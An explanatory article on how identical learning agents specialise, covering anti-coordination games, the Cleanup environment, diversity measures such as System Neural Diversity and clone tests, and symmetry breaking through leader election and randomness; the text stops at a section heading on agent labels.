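# How identical learning agents come to specialise

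## What does it mean for identical agents to specialise?

Specialisation is the process by which members of a group come to hold different roles. A role is a lasting pattern of behaviour that distinguishes one member from the others and is relevant to the task. The cause is often obvious from the start. In a team of a drone and a wheeled robot, for example, the drone does the scouting because only it can fly. Specialisation is harder to explain when the members begin alike. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) trained teams of five simulated soccer players with identical bodies and a shared score. In some teams, one player became a goalkeeper although nobody had assigned the position. A similar puzzle arises in ant colonies, where workers that look the same do different jobs, and in groups of programs that all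 run the same language model. Game theory, biology and machine learning can each help explain how this happens, but they use "identical" and "different" in several ways.

### Agents, rewards and games

An agent is a program, animal or person that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that senses a wall and turns. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes, such as turning left when there is a wall ahead. A policy may include chance, so the robot might turn left seven times in ten and right otherwise. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on stored numbers called weights. Changing the weights can therefore change how the agent responds to the same observation.

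A reward is a number that an agent receives after acting, such as one point for each apple it picks. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains the agent by trial and error, adjusting the agent's weights so that actions which preceded high reward become more likely. A robot that wandered towards a tree by chance and earned a point will head for trees more often. The algorithm usually aims to maximise the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) multiplied each reward by 0.99 for every time step of delay, so a point 100 steps away was worth about 0.37 of a point now. This discounting is one reason why work with delayed rewards is harder to learn.

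With several agents, the designer must also decide how to divide the reward among them. Under individual reward, each agent gets the points for the apples it picks, while under shared reward, every agent gets the team's total. Shared reward removes any conflict of interest, but an agent that stands idle while its teammates harvest receives as much as they do, so the reward gives the learning algorithm little information about that agent's own contribution.

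In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. For example, if everyone drives on the left, no driver does better by moving to the right. An anti-coordination game is one in which players do best by choosing different actions. For example, when two people reach a door wide enough for one, they do best if one goes first and the other waits.

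The smallest example has two agents and two jobs. Each agent earns one point if they choose different jobs and nothing if they choose the same one. In two of the equilibria, one agent takes job A and the other takes job B. In the third, each agent tosses a fair coin to choose. Neither can gain by changing strategy, because the other is equally likely to choose either job, but they choose the same job half the time and so earn half a point each on average. This is the only equilibrium in which both agents follow the same strategy, which *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defines as a symmetric Nash equilibrium. Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game with interchangeable players has at least one. Identical agents can therefore always reach an equilibrium by following the same strategy, but in this game they earn half of what they would by taking different jobs.

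### Three senses of "identical"

In the loosest sense, agents are identical if they have the same abilities and the same objective. *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) classifies teams by whether their members differ physically, for example in sensors or motors, and by whether they differ in behaviour. It then divides behavioural differences by whether the agents pursue the same objective. Specialisation among identical agents belongs in the class of robots with the same bodies and the same objective but different policies. This class can include agents that compete for a limited resource under the same reward rule, so agents with the same objective need not share a single reward.

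Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025) make finer distinctions in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They say two agents can differ in what they observe, how the world affects them, how they affect the world, what earns them reward, and their policy. Agents with the same abilities and objective can differ only in their policy.

It can be hard to tell by inspection whether two agents are of the same type. Two robots facing each other from opposite ends of a corridor never see the same thing, yet it seems wrong to call them different kinds of robot. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer an exact test. Two agents are of the same type if swapping them, and relabelling the situations, actions and observations to fit, also swaps their expected rewards, in every situation and for every policy the team could follow.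 The corridor robots meet this condition when the map is reflected as they are swapped.

Sharing a reward is not enough to make agents interchangeable under this test. If only one of two robots has a gripper, they still differ even when they receive the same score. Agents that behave differently, such as a goalkeeper and a striker, can still be of the same type, because the test concerns all possible policies and a trained team displays only one.

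In a stricter sense, identical agents also start with the same weights. Each agent has its own network, which changes with that agent's experience, but all the networks compute the same policy before training begins. Many experiments with separate networks do not quite meet this standard, because each network's initial weights are set randomly. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) gave each agent a private adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen language model. They list the adapters' random starting values among the factors that determine which agent drifts towards which role.

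Agents are identical in the strictest sense when they have the same weights throughout. Engineers often train one network that every agent in the team uses, a practice called parameter sharing, because all the agents' experience then helps improve a single policy. Copies of one language model are also identical in this way. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied such copies in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, giving them separate contexts (the text each copy has to work from) and no shared memory. If two agents with the same weights receive exactly the same input, they have exactly the same probabilities of choosing each action. They can act differently only if their inputs differ or if each picks an action at random from those probabilities and the picks happen to differ. Designers sometimes make the inputs differ by giving each agent a label, such as its number in the team.

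### Two senses of "different"

An agent may keep one role permanently, or agents may switch roles as the situation demands. We can tell these cases apart by asking what an agent would do in its teammate's place. Bettini and colleagues computed what each of their soccer players would have done from every other player's position. The goalkeeper still headed for its own goal, so its role was part of its policy and did not depend on its position.

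The corridor is the opposite case. In the 2023 experiments, Bettini and colleagues placed two physically identical robots at the ends of a passage too narrow for both, with recesses in the middle where one could pull aside. Two robots sharing a single policy learned to get past each other, with their positions and speeds determining which gave way. Either robot would have done what the other did if placed in the other's situation. On real robots, whose speed readings contain errors, the pair with the shared policy kept switching which one gave way, and only five of ten runs finished within a minute. Robots with separate policies did as well as they had in simulation.

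Biologists have debated the same distinction for decades. Gordon (2015), in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, argues that "division of labour" is a misleading description of ant colonies because there is little evidence that individual workers stick to one task. In both ants and honey bees, a worker's task changes with the number of workers available and with what the others are doing. She calls this task allocation. Its advantage is that any worker can replace another, whereas a janitor in a restaurant cannot replace a trained chef.

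Her generalisation has exceptions. McGregor, Uslu and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation*, used a robotic system to heat and cool the floor under colonies of the ant *Camponotus floridanus*, which made the ants move their young. A small number of workers were highly specialised in this task, and the colonies showed little flexibility when the researchers removed such workers. Both patterns therefore occur in ants, and researchers have to determine which one a species shows for each task.

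Whether agents seem specialised also depends on how long we observe them. People who take turns at a chore can look like specialists over a minute, even though they share the work equally over an hour. In the strict sense, agents specialise only if the differences between them outlast the situation, although taking turns also divides the work.

### The Cleanup game

A video game called Cleanup illustrates these distinctions. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for five players; the version in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test environments for groups of agents, has seven. The players move about a map with an orchard in one part and a river in another. They earn points only by collecting apples, which are worth one point each. Dirt builds up in the river at a steady rate. Apples grow more slowly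 as the river gets dirtier, and past a certain level of dirt they stop growing. A player can remove dirt only from the stretch of river just in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard to clean. Players can also zap one another with a beam, which removes the target from the game for 50 time steps.

The growth rule is simple enough to write down. Let *F* be the fraction of the river that is dirty. In the settings that Hughes and colleagues used for learning agents in 2025, the chance that an apple grows back in a given time step is

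0.03 × (0.32 − *F*) / 0.32

and zero once *F* reaches 0.32. A spotless river gives a chance of 3% and a river that is 16% dirty gives half that. A new patch of dirt appears every second step on average. If the river had 100 squares and nobody cleaned, growth would stop after about 64 steps of a 1,000-step episode. The players could finish the apples already on the trees, and after that a team in which everyone eats would get nothing. In training the situation was harsher still: each episode began with the river already too dirty and the orchard empty, so without some cleaning no agent ever earned a point.

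A team in which everyone cleans does no better, since nobody is in the orchard to pick. The best arrangement lies in between, and a toy calculation shows where. Suppose that each full-time cleaner adds 10 apples a minute to the orchard's growth, that three cleaners are enough to keep the river spotless, and that an eater can pick at most 8 apples a minute. (The numbers are invented; the shape of the result is what matters.)

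| Cleaners | Eaters | Apples grown per minute | Most the eaters can pick | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 48 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 1 | 30 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Three cleaners and four eaters do best. Under shared reward this split is also a Nash equilibrium, because a cleaner who left for the orchard would cut everyone's reward from 30 to 20, and an eater who left for the river would cut it to 24. But there are 35 equally good ways to choose three cleaners from seven agents, so the reward determines how many agents should clean but not which ones.

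Under individual reward, each eater gets 7.5 apples a minute and each cleaner gets nothing. A cleaner that switches to eating gains 4 apples a minute, a fifth of the remaining 20, while the team loses 10. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) traces this dilemma to the fact that an agent cannot harvest and clean at the same time.

Real players divide their time less starkly. Hughes and colleagues had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five and classed each player in each episode as having cleaned a fair amount or only a little. When all five cleaned, each collected 372 apples on average. When none did much, each collected 110, which is above zero partly because these episodes began with a clean river and a full orchard. A lone cleaner among four shirkers collected 150, and a lone shirker among four cleaners collected 466. These are averages over groups that chose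 their own behaviour, so they show only roughly what one person would have gained by changing. If we take them at face value, though, Cleanup is an anti-coordination game, in which a player collects more by shirking when everyone else cleans and by cleaning when nobody else does.

None of this requires lasting roles. If all seven agents in the table took turns so that three were always at the river, the team would still collect 30 apples a minute, minus the apples lost to time spent walking back and forth. The human groups that did well relied on taking turns. The game rewards a split of the work at each moment, and permanent cleaners and eaters are one way to get it.

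When a team does specialise, there are therefore three things to explain: how the difference between agents starts, why it lasts, and whether it helps the team. If seven agents begin alike, something has to send one of them to the river while another stays among the trees. A single trip to the river is not a role, so something must also keep bringing the same agent back. A stable split is not necessarily a good one. The seven agents that Mao and Perrault trained under shared reward settled into three eaters, three cleaners and a helper that hardly moved, and explaining how that arrangement arose does not show whether it serves the team.

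## How can one tell whether agents have specialised?

Researchers use several measures to tell whether agents hold different roles, and their results can differ because they measure different things. System Neural Diversity compares what agents would do in the same situation, while the specialisation index describes how narrowly a single agent concentrates. Cosine similarity compares records of what agents actually did. The clone test measures how much worse a team performs when its members become copies of one another.

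### System Neural Diversity

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, turn the question of what each agent would do in a teammate's place into a number. They let the team act for a number of episodes and record what every agent observes. They then feed each recorded observation to every agent's policy and compare the results. For a team of *n* agents with policies π₁ to πₙ, and a set *O* of recorded observations, the score is

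SND = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)|*O*|) × Σ*ᵢ*<*ⱼ* Σ*ₒ* *W*(π*ᵢ*(*o*), π*ⱼ*(*o*))

where |*O*| is the number of observations and *W* is the distance between two agents' action probabilities. A team of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the score is just the average of *W* over all pairs and all observations.

*W* is the Wasserstein distance. If we picture each agent's probabilities as a heap of sand spread along a line of possible actions, the distance is the least effort needed to reshape one heap into the other, which depends on how much sand has to move and how far. If both agents are certain what to do, it equals the gap between their actions. A more common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, instead grows towards infinity as two policies become more certain, even if their actions are almost the same.

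Suppose two agents sit on opposite sides of a rowing boat, and each chooses a force between −1 (full backward) and +1 (full forward). To turn the boat, one chooses −1 and the other +1, so the distance between their choices is 2. SND is 2 if they choose opposite extremes in every situation, and 1 if they do so in half the situations and act alike in the rest.

Bettini and colleagues ran this task with two agents on each side. In the ideal team, the four pairs of agents on opposite sides have a distance of 2, and the two pairs on the same side act alike and have a distance of 0. The average over all six pairs gives an SND of 8/6, or about 1.33. The researchers then trained teams with a method that holds SND at a chosen value. Teams held at 1.33 earned the highest reward, and teams held at 0.5 or 2 earned less, so a higher SND is not always better.

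The score also falls as more agents share a role. If a goalkeeper is at distance *x* from each of four identical outfield players, SND is 0.4*x*. With ten outfield players it drops to 0.18*x*, although the goalkeeper is as distinctive as before. Finding out which agent differs from the rest requires looking at the distance between each pair.

SND is a poor guide to whether differences matter, because its formula does not include reward. Two cleaners that sweep the river in different patterns raise the score even if they remove the same amount of dirt. In the soccer study, Bettini and colleagues found that some teams with no limit on their diversity reached extreme values of SND and failed the task. The choice of observations can also distort the score. A goalkeeper that has never left its own half has had no training near the opponents' goal, so its policy may produce arbitrary actions there,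 and those actions count towards the score.

SND can also be zero when agents behave differently. In another experiment, two physically identical robots carried a bar through a gap, with a weight fixed nearer one end. A single shared policy earned the maximum reward because it could infer from each robot's observations which end that robot was carrying. The robots acted differently, but SND was zero by definition because they shared a policy. Robots with separate policies earned the same reward with a clearly positive SND and, as in the corridor, performed better when sensor readings contained errors.

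Another method is to compare the actions agents actually take. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each agent's mix of actions departs from the team's average mix. The divergence is zero when all agents take the same actions in the same proportions. For two agents, it is highest when one only cleans and the other only eats, even if they share a policy and differ only because they started in different places. When agents take turns, the result also depends on how long they are recorded.

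### The specialisation index

Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, measures concentration in one agent at a time. Li's learners are forecasting programs that compete under changing conditions, such as rising, falling, sideways and volatile markets. Each learner has a set of shares that add up to 1, and its share for a condition grows when it wins under that condition. The index is

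SI = 1 − *H* / log *R*

where *R* is the number of conditions and *H* is the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread. To find *H*, multiply each share by its logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign. Equal shares give the largest possible entropy, log *R*, and an index of 0. A learner with its whole share in one condition has an entropy of 0 and an index of 1.

Take a learner with shares of 0.75, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.08. Using natural logarithms, the four terms are 0.216, 0.217, 0.202 and 0.202, so *H* is about 0.837. The maximum for four conditions is log 4, or 1.386. The index is 1 − 0.837/1.386, which is about 0.40. (Li's table of example learners lists this one at 0.58, which does not follow from the formula.)

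A learner with three-quarters of its share in one condition can have an index of only 0.40, because its small shares in the other conditions add a lot of entropy. At 0.40, it is spread as widely as a learner that divides itself equally among 2.3 conditions. A learner that splits itself evenly between two conditions and ignores the other two has a higher index, 0.50, even though it has no single favourite. The index thus depends heavily on how many conditions a learner avoids.

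The more serious weakness is that the index does not compare agents with each other. If eight learners all put their whole share into rising markets, each learner's index and the average are all 1, but none of them covers the other markets. Li concedes this in a proof about environments with only one condition, where every learner can have a high index even though the population has no diversity.

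In *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by scoring the population as a whole. They trained initially identical networks to fill in the hidden parts of pictures from six sources, including aerial photographs, faces and flowers. For each picture, they recorded which network had the smallest error. Their specialisation score measures how much the source of a picture reveals about which network will do best on it, as a fraction of the maximum possible. If one network is best on everything, the score is 0.

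Even this score can be high when most of the population is idle. Suppose there are four networks and four equally common kinds of picture. One network is best on three kinds, a second is best on the fourth, and the other two are never best. The kind of picture then determines the best network, so the specialisation score is a perfect 1. Davtyan and colleagues therefore report a second number, utilisation, which is the entropy of the "best network" assignments divided by its maximum. In this example, utilisation is 0.41.

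Both numbers depend only on which network is best, so a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. To check whether the differences were useful, Davtyan and colleagues compared their populations with a single network trained on all the pictures. Populations that divided the pictures by content did better than the single network. A population of the same size that divided them at random did worse, so the gain did not come simply from having more networks.

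### Comparing profiles of behaviour

Cosine similarity needs no access to an agent's policy, so it suits agents that can only be watched. The researcher lists how often each agent did each of several things and treats the list as an arrow. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *aₖbₖ* / (√Σ*aₖ*² × √Σ*bₖ*²)

Counts cannot be negative, so the result lies between 0, for agents with no behaviour in common, and 1, for agents with the same proportions of each behaviour. Suppose one Cleanup player cleans 80 times and eats 20 times, while another cleans 20 times and eats 80 times. The top of the fraction is 3,200 and the bottom is 6,800, which gives a similarity of 0.47.

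The answer depends on which actions the researcher counts. If both players also walk 200 steps and the researcher includes walking in the profile, the similarity rises to 0.92 and the division of labour hardly shows. The similarity also doesn't depend on how much work each player does. A player that cleans 8 times and eats twice has a similarity of exactly 1 with a player that cleans 80 times and eats 20 times.

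A similarity below 1 is not enough to establish roles either, since chance alone produces some variation. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) profiled language models in group conversations by five traits of their messages. Even eight copies of one model had an average similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.56 for a group of different models. The specialisation index needs a baseline for the same reason, as Li found that learners choosing their methods at random averaged about 0.13. A single profile also doesn't show that a difference lasts. To test this, one can split the recording in two and check whether each agent's second half resembles its own first half more closely than it resembles its teammates'.

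### The clone test

One can test whether a team depends on the differences between its members by removing those differences. *Emergent Heterogeneous Strategies from Homogeneous Capabilities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Fernandez, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to a simulated chase in which three predators pursued one prey in a bounded two-dimensional space. The predators had the same size, top speed and acceleration. The prey was 33% smaller, accelerated 33% faster and had a 30% higher top speed, so a lone predator that simply ran after it had little chance of catching it.

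The researchers used two models, each with three predators and a prey, trained in separate runs of 100,000 episodes. Whenever any predator touched the prey, all three predators received the same reward and the prey received an equal penalty. Each predator had its own network. All four agents learned at the same time, using a method that draws on every agent's observations and actions during training but has each agent act only on its own observations afterwards.

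For each model they then tested four teams: the original trio, three copies of the first predator, three copies of the second and three copies of the third. Every team played 1,000 episodes of 1,000 time steps. In both models the original trio hit the prey more often than any clone team. The clone teams also differed from one another, and in statistical tests the probability of differences this large arising by luck was well below one in a thousand. Starting positions were random in every episode, so the trio's advantage did not come from each predator starting in a familiar place.

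Fernandez and colleagues concluded that each predator had learned a different strategy that helped the team. They also tested two kinds of hand-programmed predator. A chaser heads for the prey's current position. An interceptor uses the prey's velocity to head for a point where it can meet the prey or, if it is too slow, get as close as possible. The table gives the average hits per episode against the trained prey from each model.

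| Predators | Hits on first prey | Hits on second prey |
|---|---|---|
| 3 interceptors | 1.55 | 1.44 |
| 2 interceptors, 1 chaser | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| 1 interceptor, 2 chasers | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 3 chasers | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Here the best team had three identical members, because interception is the better strategy and adding a chaser weakened the team. The clone test shows whether differences between members help a team, which a measure of difference such as SND does not. Three interceptors and three chasers both have an SND of zero, yet the interceptors make ten times as many hits. A team of two interceptors and a chaser has a positive SND, but it improves when a third interceptor replaces the chaser. The trained trio, by contrast, got worse whichever member the researchers copied.

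### Do failing clones prove specialisation?

A team of clones can fail even when the original agents had no distinct roles. Agents that learn together adapt to one another's habits, so a policy may do badly with any teammate it has not trained with, including a copy of itself. For example, one predator might leave a gap on its left because a particular teammate always covered that side. Three copies of it would all leave the gap open, even if the original three had chased the prey in much the same way.

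*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presents a measure of this kind of adaptation, joint policy correlation. Researchers train the same pair of agents several times from scratch, then pair the first agent from one run with the second agent from another. They compare the average reward of these mixed pairs with that of pairs that trained together. In one game, agents that had learned independently lost about a third of their reward when paired with partners from other runs. In two other games, which seem to require little coordination, there was no noticeable loss.

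However, agents that do worse with strangers may still have specialised. Suppose the first agent became the cleaner and the second the eater in one run, and they took the opposite jobs in another. The first agent from the first run and the second agent from the other are both cleaners, so they fail because their roles clash. A fair test has to replace each agent with a stranger in the same role.

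*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) tested a setup close to this arrangement, in which the agents' abilities fixed their jobs. Observers spotted targets and drones caught them. Agents with separate networks averaged a reward of 125 with their training partners and 129 when a policy trained by a different algorithm replaced one of them. Results varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of around 150, so a modest loss could have gone unnoticed. Still, adapting to particular partners does not always make a team fragile.

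The most convincing evidence of specialisation would be a team that still performs well when members are replaced by agents from another team with the same roles, but fails when they are replaced by copies of their teammates. Fernandez and colleagues had two trained teams of three predators, but they tested each team only against copies of its own members. Their result shows that the predators' policies complemented one another, but not whether the predators had distinct jobs or only habits that fitted together.

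The success of clones can also be misread, because a team may divide its work even when its members are interchangeable. Suppose that every Cleanup player follows the rule "clean if you are among the three players nearest the river, and otherwise eat". Seven copies of any one player would do as well as the original team, and at every moment three would be cleaning while four ate. Like the corridor robots that shared a policy, the players would have no lasting roles.

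## What makes identical agents behave differently at all?

Suppose two agents have the same deterministic policy, the same memory and the same observations. They must choose the same action. If the environment responds to both in the same way, they next observe the same thing and store the same memory, so they keep choosing the same actions for as long as they run. If the learning rule is also deterministic, the agents cannot learn different roles, because agents with the same experience change their weights in the same way.

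Symmetry breaking is the first event that makes interchangeable agents act differently. It requires at least one of these conditions to fail.

### Why identical processors cannot choose a leader

Computer scientists met this problem in networks of identical processors. In leader election, the processors exchange messages until exactly one becomes the leader and the rest are set as non-leaders. Angluin proved in 1980 that no deterministic program can guarantee this when the processors form a ring. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, summarise her argument with a ring of four. Processors on opposite sides of the ring are always in the same state, so if one becomes a leader, the opposite one does too, and the program either elects two leaders or never finishes.

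The lecture notes *Leader Election* prove by induction that identical processors working in step in a ring have matching states after any number of rounds. They all start in the same state. In each round they send and receive the same messages and do the same calculation, so their states still match at the end of the round. Telling every processor the size of the ring makes no difference, because they all learn the same fact.

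The same thing happens if each processor has to pick a different colour from its neighbours. If they all start red and switch to avoid a clash, they all turn blue, then all turn red again in the next round. *LoopBench* (2025), a test of language-model agents on tasks of this kind, excludes deterministic greedy rules from its comparison because they provably fail on symmetric rings.

The proof no longer applies once one processor differs from all the others. In a star-shaped network, the hub has many neighbours and every other processor has one, so the rule "lead if you have more than one neighbour" picks out the hub. Giving each processor a unique number also solves the problem, because the one with the highest number can lead.

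### The XOR game

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the game in which two agents earn a point only by choosing different jobs. They call it the XOR game, after "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Each agent chooses a job, action 0 or action 1, at the same time as the other and without observing anything first.

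If the agents share a policy that chooses action 0 with probability *p*, there are two ways to earn the point. The first agent chooses 0 and the second chooses 1, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), or the reverse happens, with the same probability. The average reward is therefore

2*p*(1 − *p*)

which is 0 if the policy always makes the same choice, 0.18 if *p* is 0.9, and at most 0.5, when *p* is one half. No amount of training can raise a shared policy above this limit. With separate policies, one agent can always choose 0 and the other always choose 1, which earns the full point every time.

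The loss grows with team size. Fu and colleagues also describe a version in which *n* agents choose among *n* actions and earn the point only if all their choices differ. The best shared policy picks each action equally often and succeeds with probability *n*!/*nⁿ*, which is 22% for three agents, 9% for four and 4% for five. Separate policies can still succeed every time.

### Why one agent cannot improve the team alone

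Tossing a fair coin is the best that two agents with a shared policy can do in the XOR game, and letting just one of them change its policy cannot raise the reward. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves this for games in which all players receive the same reward. If interchangeable players follow the same strategy, and no small change made by all of them together would increase the reward, then the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so even a large change by one player cannot raise the reward.

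The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one agent could raise the reward by switching to some action. Let every agent shift a tiny probability, say one in a thousand, towards that action. In a team of two, the chance that exactly one agent switches is about two in a thousand, while the chance that both do is one in a million. Nearly all the effect therefore comes from cases in which one agent switches alone, and these raise the average reward. So a small change made by both agents would raise the reward, which contradicts the starting assumption.

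We can check the theorem on the XOR game. If the agents choose action 0 with probabilities *p* and *q*, the average reward is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

| First agent's chance of choosing 0 | Second agent's chance of choosing 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.48 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

When one agent tosses a fair coin, the other agent's choice doesn't affect the expected reward. It falls if both agents favour the same side and rises if they favour opposite sides. Emmons and colleagues point out that an engineer has to update at least two agents to improve a team from a symmetric optimum. However, a single agent can drift away from 50% without lowering the expected reward, and the other then gains by favouring the opposite side.

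Emmons and colleagues also show when such a point remains a local optimum if agents may change together in different directions. In a non-degenerate game, it does so if and only if every agent's strategy is deterministic. Roughly, a deterministic equilibrium is non-degenerate if at most one player has another action that would do equally well. An equilibrium that involves chance is non-degenerate if the outcome of the players' random choices affects the reward. The XOR game meets these conditions and its best shared strategy is to toss a coin, so that strategy is no longer a local optimum.

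The qualification about degenerate games matters. Suppose two agents can each choose a safe action, which guarantees a reward of 1 whatever the other does, or one of two risky actions. They earn slightly more than 1 if they choose different risky actions and lose 10 if they choose the same one. The best identical strategy is for both to play safe. This strategy is deterministic, but either agent can switch to a risky action without lowering the reward, and the reward rises if one shifts a little probability to the first risky action while the other shifts a little to the second.

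In other games, agents stay alike even though different roles would bring a higher reward. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that receive a reward of 1 if all choose action *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If the robots share a policy, their best attempt at the one-nine split is to choose *b* 10% of the time and *c* otherwise. This succeeds only 39% of the time, so they do better by always choosing *a*. Giving each robot its own policy does not let them move from there to the split through small changes. If every robot leaves *a* 1% of the time, they lose the reward in nearly 10% of rounds and almost never achieve the split, because all ten would have to leave *a* at once.

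The researchers generated one-step games with two to five players, two to five actions and random shared rewards to see how often the best identical strategy involves chance. It did in 36% to 60% of games, depending on their size, so in those games the agents could do better by becoming different. This never happened in games built to reward everyone most for choosing the same action. Real tasks do not have random rewards, so these percentages do not show how often roles would help in practice.

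### Starting weights

When each agent has its own network, random starting weights are enough for the agents to start behaving differently. In the XOR game, for example, one agent might start with a 51% chance of choosing action 0 and the other with a 50% chance. The second agent then does slightly better by choosing 1 more often, and once it does, the first does better by choosing 0 more often. Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies can reach the full reward through policy gradient training, which adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward. The starting weights can strongly affect which agent ends up with which action.

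Separate networks can also diverge from the same starting weights if the agents choose their training actions at random. Suppose each agent is initially equally likely to choose 0 or 1, and in the first round one chooses 0 and the other chooses 1. They earn a point, so training makes the first agent more likely to choose 0 again and the second more likely to choose 1 again. If they share a network, both adjustments apply to the same weights and cancel out.

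Fu and colleagues tested the effect in a game called Bridge, where two agents start in symmetrical positions and have to swap places across a bridge that only one can use at a time. At each step they receive a penalty that grows with their distance from their goals. Agents with separate networks scored −0.48, the best possible result, in all three training runs. Agents with a shared network and no labels averaged −0.64. In one solution the researchers illustrate, the same agent always crosses first, so the difference in weights gave the agents a fixed crossing order.

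Starting weights cannot make agents behave differently if they share one network throughout. Separate weights do not guarantee a split either, since the ten robots could start with slightly different policies and still all settle on action *a*.

### Random choice of action

Random choices can separate agents that share weights, but in the XOR game they do so at most half the time, and the agents are as likely to clash in the hundredth round as in the first. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports the same problem among language-model agents choosing targets that only one of them could take. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, separated the agents on some steps but never reliably.

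A random difference between agents lasts only if they detect it and store it. Itai and Rodeh use this idea to choose a leader on a ring of processors, each of which is given the number of processors in the ring. All the processors are active at first. In each phase, each of the *a* active processors becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, and every candidate sends a token around the ring. All the processors count the tokens that pass. If there is one token, its sender becomes the leader. If there are several, only the candidates stay active for the next phase. If there are none, the active processors repeat the phase.

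With two processors, exactly one volunteers half the time, so they need two phases on average. As the ring grows, the average approaches 2.44 phases. Getting around Angluin's result means accepting that the process could, in principle, go on forever. But once a leader emerges, every processor stores the outcome and stops drawing random numbers, so the leader chosen by chance keeps that role.

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that share a neural network. At every time step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it to the team. It then ignores information about teammates with lower numbers, but still sees everything about the task. The agent with the highest number therefore ignores all its teammates, while the one with the lowest takes all of them into account. As a result,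 the agents process different information even though their weights and surroundings are the same.

The researchers prove that identical agents can solve the XOR game for *n* agents and *n* actions exactly as reliably as they can draw *n* different random numbers. If two agents each draw a string of *k* random bits, the chance that the strings differ is 1 − 1/2*ᵏ*. That chance is one half for a single bit, the same as if each agent tossed a coin to choose its action, and 99.9% for ten bits.

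In experiments by Patil and colleagues, agents using the ranking succeeded every time in XOR games with two and three agents. Six other training methods scored 0 when each agent took its most probable action. When the agents sampled their actions, these methods scored 0.5 with two agents and 0.22 with three, as the formula for shared policies predicts. When the researchers replaced the ranking with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, the scores matched those of the six methods. The agents therefore needed a way to compare their random numbers, as well as the randomness itself.

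The ranking makes a solution possible, but the agents still have to learn it. With five agents choosing at random, fewer than 4% of attempts earn any reward, and training failed even when the researchers added rewards for partial progress. Agents trained in pairs on a game with three actions also scored 0 when a third agent joined them. The ranking divides the work at each step, but it does not by itself give any agent a lasting role, because the agents draw new numbers every time and the one that ranks first at one step may rank last at the next.

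### Different positions and observations

Some teams of identical agents can break symmetry only through differences in their starting positions. In *Leader Election for Anonymous Asynchronous Agents in Arbitrary Networks*, Dereniowski and Pelc (2012) study identical agents that move around a network whose junctions have no labels. To elect a leader, the agents must discover asymmetries in their starting positions by exploring the network and meeting one another.

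Differences in position are often enough to make identical agents behave differently. Patil and colleagues tested their agents on a task in which food reappears at a random place each time an agent collects it. Agents without the random ranking did about as well as agents with it, because the food's changing location already gave each agent a different view. In Cleanup, the rule "clean if you are among the three players nearest the river" also splits a team by position. But if two players tie for third nearest, a deterministic policy that treats them alike will send both or neither.

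Differences in position may also stop being useful when conditions change. Patil and colleagues trained agents on simulated battles from the video game StarCraft, then tested them on a larger battle without further training. Agents without the ranking won every battle of the kind they had trained on but none of the larger ones. Agents with the ranking won 83% of the familiar battles and 50% of the larger ones. The researchers infer that the first group had relied on differences that the training environment supplied. However, the evidence comes from only one pair of battle scenarios. They also suggest that the ranking made agents learn a more general solution, which could account for some of the gain.

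An agent can keep its job after it moves only if something other than its position still distinguishes it from the other agents, such as private weights, a memory or a label.

### Agent labels

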